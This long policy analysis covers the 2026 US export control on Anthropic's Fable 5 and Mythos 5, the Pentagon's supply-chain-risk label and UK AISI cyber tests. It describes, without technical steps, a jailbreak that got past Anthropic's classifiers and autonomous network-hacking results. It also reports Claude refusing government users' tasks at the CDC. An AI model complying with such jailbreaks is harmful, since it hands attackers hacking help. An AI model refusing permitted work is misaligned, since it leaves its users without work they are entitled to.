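Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. That Friday the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "until further notice" it would need a licence to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). In export law a foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the licence requirement also covered some people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

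Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because the ban took effect immediately and the company could not check customers' nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card do not show a customer's citizenship. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### How using a model can count as an export

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technical plans to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export", even though the plans never leave the building.

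The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

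These grounds probably do not cover someone who types a question into a chatbot. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. BIS told companies in three opinions, published between 2009 and 2014 and still on its website, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

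The government could reply that access to a model's answers may give away part of its technology, because a foreign developer can train its own model on a huge number of those answers, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

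A more promising theory, from Rozenshtein, is that an answer containing working attack code might itself be a controlled export, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answers.

The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using such a rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The firm accepts that the risk had a factual basis, given what the public already knew of the models' abilities. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

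The department therefore had a reasonable case for controlling the weights, or for denying Chinese and Russian agencies access to the models, but a much weaker case for cutting off an office worker in Toronto.

### The evidence, and who could check it

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, a good enough jailbreak would give any Fable subscriber the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

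David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein relays. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and they reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power.

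Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that people already knew about. Anthropic also wrote that Lutnick had not explained the security concern in his letter and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

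By 30 June Anthropic had studied Amazon's report and repeated the work with other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tried could write such code too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

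If these results are right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings took much the same view, saying the testers had asked what any defender would ask. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake. Although its comparison shows that weaker models could find these particular flaws, it does not show how much further the same method would have taken someone using Fable on a harder target.

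The two sides also had no shared definition of a serious jailbreak. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. As a safety margin, it deliberately sets them to block many harmless requests too. A jailbreak that only gets these harmless requests past the classifiers has defeated a safeguard without producing anything dangerous, and Anthropic says Amazon's finding was of this kind.

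Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, officials could have stated and explained their rating of the Amazon finding without publishing the method.

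CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was the obvious body to settle the facts. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

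Both accounts could be true, since a strong safeguard may still be too weak for so capable a model. Only CAISI's findings could show whether that was the reason, and CAISI may no longer be free to publish them. According to ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations, though this is a weak source for so important a claim.

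Few people inside the government had a chance to object either. Kessler said the letter had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the law does not require their approval for an is-informed letter. The think tank CEPA pointed out that American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, but this did not stop the government from sending the letter.

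On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress tried to check the decision by sending Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked to see the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, and whether the government had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session.

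That offer removes the best excuse for silence, because even a jailbreak too dangerous to publish can safely be described to members of Congress behind closed doors. Five Democratic senators were still questioning the basis for the restriction shortly before a White House meeting on 4 August, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The terms of the return

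Lutnick lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he told Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, as Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

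In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

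In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, help from Anthropic's technical staff during tests, and significant computing power for government research.

The classifier can be a proper reason to lift a restriction, because testers can retry the old method and count how often it works. But Lutnick's first letter set no such condition, and the four members of Congress had to ask what criteria would lead to a reversal and who would decide. The terms of the return also went well beyond fixing the fault. They included a share of Anthropic's computers, which isn't needed to confirm that a classifier works.

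The export licence requirement had given US officials a say over who could use Mythos 5, and they kept some of that control after the requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with them on when partners outside the approved group of American organisations could regain access to the model.

### OpenAI's voluntary delay

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

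OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of organisations given access at around 20. Officials were to approve customers case by case. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials believed the delay would help intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

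There was some reason to worry about Sol, the strongest of the three versions. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. When testers set it to work on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI thought the limited preview was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, but it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

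CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the green light, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted," and pointed to the disclaimer in Trump's order.

This is legally correct, since OpenAI would have broken no rule by launching in June. But two weeks before OpenAI's preview, the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's best models off the market in a single evening. Kessler himself connected that action to the procedure in the order when a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignores the procedure.

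On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was also deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. Approval went through a government programme named Gold Eagle, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House again called participation voluntary, and CNBC's two sources again disputed this. If the sources were right, Anthropic could no longer freely choose its partners as it had in April.

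### A framework behind closed doors

The 60 days in Trump's order ran out on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmarks secret but does not require the framework to be classified. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the government was not going to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

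Representatives of more than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August, and some of it leaked through Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the government's 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, only some employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Various officials would share the review, with no single office in charge. It was unclear whether a foreign government could ever be a trusted partner.

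The rules on storage and logging are sensible, because a government that collects unreleased models becomes a target for thieves. Secrecy about the tests is also reasonable, for the same reasons AISI keeps its methods confidential.

But these reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish who decides, how long a decision may take, what a trusted partner has to show and how a company can contest a ruling.

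The secrecy also gives the big developers a commercial advantage, because they have read the rules and companies that the White House did not invite have to guess at them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the rules published.

At the end of that month the White House announced a more public arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is not legally binding. It relies on stronger internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

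On 3 December company leaders and the chairs of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for its four main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that the companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors. Minimum standards for oversight are due by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

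Independent auditors could do some of the checking that was missing in June. If a company disputed a jailbreak, an auditor could test it and publish a conclusion. But auditors hired by the companies will have no authority to ask the NSA why it covered one model and not another, or the Commerce Department for its evidence.

### Licensing without a statute

Days after the June directive, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that companies now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a system of "soft compliance". She says in Gao's report that the programme is voluntary in name, but that a company cannot refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

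A licensing law normally sets out who needs a licence, what an applicant must prove, how long the decision may take and where to appeal. OpenAI had no such rules to rely on in June. It had to wait until officials were satisfied, and there was no formal refusal it could challenge in court. In this respect, an informal request can be harder on a company than a licence requirement.

Defenders of the government's approach can point out that Mythos had shown that a model could find and exploit flaws faster than maintainers could repair them. DW reported that American officials worried the Russian and Chinese militaries or intelligence services would do the same. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, while a regulation usually takes months and a statute can take years. Mayer Brown notes that the government used the tools it had against what it saw as a significant threat, and that it could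 still write more precise controls later. The law professor Théodore Christakis allows in *The Anthropic episode* that the directive may reflect a legitimate security concern, but he leaves open whether it was misguided or disproportionate.

This justifies an emergency power well, including the power to act on a Friday evening with incomplete evidence, but it does little to justify running the system by private letter and phone call after the emergency. By September the government had already had three months to publish a standard, and its own order had given it a deadline.

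Some critics suspected that the real motive was to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

Other facts make revenge a less likely motive. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the White House approached OpenAI within two weeks, and Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days. Anthropic had also said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarks that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

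The motive remains unproven. It would have mattered less if there had been a published standard, because anyone could have checked Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 against it to see whether the government was treating them alike.

The charge of favouritism concerns the trusted partners, which the order lets AI developers and officials choose. A bank that gets a new model weeks before its competitors can repair its software first. Just Security's critique compares this to patronage and cites a law firm that was already advising clients to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves for selection. It also argues that the leading developers benefit, because a partnership with the White House protects them from smaller competitors.

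Events since then support only part of this. Large companies helped write the rules and saw them first, but Anthropic still lost 18 days of sales, and OpenAI publicly complained about having to limit its launch. Large companies have gained influence over the system, but it can still be used against them without warning.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Two days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model with unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. On the night of the shutdown,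 Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power if it came from a statute with a fair and transparent process.

A rich developer can easily favour tests that smaller ones may struggle to afford. Still, Amodei's proposal would have allowed the government to stop Fable 5 if an outside tester had confirmed the danger. Kessler took a different view when a congressman brought up rules in July, saying he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

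### Whom the measures covered, and for how long

The June directive covered far too many people, even if the government was right about the danger. If officials feared Chinese and Russian intelligence services, they had no need to shut out British banks or Anthropic's foreign engineers. A nationality check is also weak protection against hackers, who can break into an American's account. If GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's demonstration, the directive was also too narrow, because anyone could do the same with OpenAI's model. A demand to fix Fable's safeguards within a few days would have suited the problem better. Sacks maintains that officials asked for this and Anthropic refused. That makes the exchange important evidence, but nobody outside the government and Anthropic has seen it.

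The unpublished framework exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This makes some sense while open models trail closed ones by several months, because defenders have had time to prepare for what open models can do. But while a company can switch off a closed model at any time, as Anthropic did in June, a review of an open model can prevent harm only before release, when the framework doesn't require one.

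The first measure lasted eighteen days, which is short for a security measure, but nothing in the first letter would have stopped it from lasting eighteen months. Trump's order has no expiry date. Its classified threshold could be a good way to end control over a particular model if the NSA raised it whenever defenders learned to cope with a given level of hacking ability. Older models would then fall below the threshold and become ordinary products. If the NSA instead always covers the leading models, the reviews will never end. Companies and the public cannot tell which approach the agency has chosen.

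## The Pentagon labels Anthropic a security risk

In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a security risk for refusing to lift two limits on military use. The Commerce Department restricted the company's models three months later, when officials thought its safeguards blocked too little. The Defense Department used a label that Congress had created mainly with saboteurs in mind, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could use the label this way.

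### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use were already fairly permissive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might pick a target and launch a strike on its own.

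In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about people and have too few analysts to read them, but a model could read them all. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

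On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept the new term. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits.

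Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. On Friday afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation the following Tuesday.

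### A label made for saboteurs

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases, whether as a contractor or subcontractor. The typical danger is hidden, such as code that a software maker plants to spy on its users or make a system fail in wartime. Hegseth relied on two laws that define supply-chain risk in similar ways. Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress assigned challenges under the second law to a single appeals court.

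| | Section 3252, the older defense procurement law | Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
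| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the Secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

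All the measures were in force together for less than a month. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. Together, the rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to keep working with other agencies, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The government later argued that the label had done little harm, citing reports of Anthropic's growing revenue. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company at the time.

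### The California ruling

The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with undisputed evidence that it cannot alter a model, shut it down or see what users ask it once the military has installed it. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it.

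The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version of Claude. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. Michael's memo attributed the distrust partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

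Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had violated due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the older law, because openly refusing a contract term is very different from covert sabotage. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

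Officials had not behaved as if they feared a saboteur, either. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos in April.

Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

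### The appeals court ruling

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) started from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These refusals had stopped government users more than once. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the judges used dictionary definitions to interpret the 2018 law. To "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse tasks poses the risk described in the law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

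Anthropic's lack of access to installed models did not change the result, because the Pentagon will need newer versions and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news blog Bot Mutiny, quotes a statement that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority also relied on an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this raised the question of whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

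Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

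Henderson has the stronger argument, though the majority can fairly say that Congress chose "any person" in 2018 when it could have repeated "an adversary". If skilfully controlling a product is enough to meet the definition, it covers every software company that limits what its product does, and the Secretary alone decides which of them to exclude. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also argues that the legislative history points to narrower threats than the dictionary does.

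The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, so the two interpretations are compatible. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. The timing partly supports the majority, because Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract. However, newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael's memo lists the publicity among its reasons. The refusal probably triggered the designation, but it does not explain why Trump barred agencies with no military role from using Claude, or why he and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media before anyone had written an assessment.

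On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force.

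### Whether the exclusion fitted the threat

A model that refuses an order during a military operation is dangerous, because an officer who depends on Claude to sort incoming reports has no time to dispute a refusal. But there was little evidence that this would happen. The best-documented refusals took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two limits in dispute existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the military's systems.

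Outsiders could check the Pentagon's claim unusually well because the government filed its entire record on a public docket. Their scrutiny showed that Michael's main fear, a shutdown in mid-operation, was unfounded, but it came after the Pentagon had already penalised Anthropic. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon postpone a supplier's chance to respond if national security makes the matter urgent, and it sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation. One technical meeting in February might have cleared up the misunderstanding.

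Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing in May that the simplest way to avoid a supplier is to stop buying from it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, but the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a commercial AI model. The majority accepted that a "clean break" was quicker than examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a reasonable argument for removing Claude from military systems and from contractors' work on them. It does not justify Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, because a company that sews army uniforms and uses Claude for its payroll, for example, does not endanger military operations.

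The measure was also too narrow for the risk the majority described. Any AI developer could train a hidden refusal into the next version of its model. A competitor that accepts "all lawful uses" has promised not to do this, but the government told Lin that it would worry about secret changes by Anthropic whatever the contract said. If a contract cannot remove the danger, the Pentagon needs strict tests for every supplier's models, even those from companies that agreed to its terms.

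Hegseth set no end date for the label, and in June he refused to reconsider it. Lin took the government's argument about secret changes as an admission that accepting the new term would not have been enough for Anthropic to escape the penalties. Fear of what a company might secretly do in a future version can justify the label indefinitely, because no test of the current version can dispel it. The Pentagon could, for instance, have offered to readmit Claude once a set number of new versions had passed its tests and Anthropic had promised in writing to disclose every restriction.

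### Who should set the limits

The government's position does not depend on how it treated Anthropic. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. Michael stated that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Nobody responsible for a ship under attack would want to depend on that call. If one supplier can rule out autonomous weapons, another can rule out helping a particular ally, and the country's defense policy would then depend on the views of a few executives.

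Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and claimed only the right to withhold Claude from a few uses. His two limits need different defenses. The limit on autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability, and resembles an aircraft maker's refusal to certify a plane for weather it cannot handle. The limit on surveillance is mainly a political judgement, since the greater worry is that Claude would do the job well. The best defense of this limit is that mass surveillance used to require thousands of people, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If a model can do their work, its maker may be one of the few parties outside the government still able to refuse.

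A company's refusal is a fragile check on the state. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A refusal can stop the government only if no competitor has a comparable model and is willing to supply it. In that case, one company does hold the veto that Hegseth complained about.

Neither side should have the final say. A company should be free to turn down a contract and lose the business, and even Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work for it. But allowing "all lawful uses" lets the executive decide, often in secret, what the law allows it to do with a tool that legislators did not foresee.

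Congress could settle much of this dispute by deciding how far agencies may use AI to search Americans' records and when a person must approve a lethal strike. Those rules would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and a contract clause allowing all lawful uses would then exclude any use that broke them. Congress might also allow uses that Anthropic refuses. The company could still decline to sell, but it could no longer argue that the law was out of date.

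Congress could also restrict the use of the label. In July a defense bill included a ban on designating an American company a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms. To help a company in Anthropic's position, the ban would have to cover designations under both the 2018 law and the older one.

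## Britain's AI Security Institute and its dependence on permission

In the disputes over Fable 5 and the Pentagon's use of Claude, most of the technical evidence came from American companies or the American government, which each had something to gain from their own version. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can offer a second opinion. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But no law entitles AISI to see a model, and in September 2026 its early access to the newest American models broke down.

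### From safety to security

The British government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it responsibility for both safety and security. The institute was to study the most advanced models, including open ones, so that advances in AI would not surprise Britain or the world. Governments could base their rules on its findings.

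Developers agreed to testing before release at an international summit in November 2023, but the institute could not get some of their models, according to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*. A Commons committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused access. The Labour government that followed promised an AI bill, which would also have moved the institute to arm's length from ministers, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, but Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

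On 14 February 2025 the technology department renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also announced closer work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their systems. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the changes "the logical next step" in responsible AI development, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Critics saw a turn towards military uses. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, pointed to a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

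The AI Security Institute (AISI) gained no new powers when it was renamed. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give it binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That answer did not cover the models AISI most needs to see, which are unreleased and so not yet in use in Britain.

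### Testing Mythos and its successors

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 with two kinds of exercise. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time. In a cyber range, a model must carry out a full attack on a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

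Mythos could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anyone relying on the April test would have underestimated Mythos by May. Testers need continuing access because a developer can improve a model considerably without renaming it.

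AISI also measures how fast models' hacking abilities are growing. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its narrower hacking tasks, then finds the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tasks were too easy to measure it properly. The non-profit METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, so the general trend does not depend on one institute's choice of tasks.

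AISI responded by building a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network that experts had reviewed for security, with no route in left open on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The result probably overstates what a criminal could do with the public version, because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Even so, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

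Developers run similar tests, but AISI can test competing companies' models on the same network and publish the results together. It has no product to sell, and it usually explains why its figures may be too high or too low. Its published results are particularly useful if American officials did tell CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

### A flaw that came to light by accident

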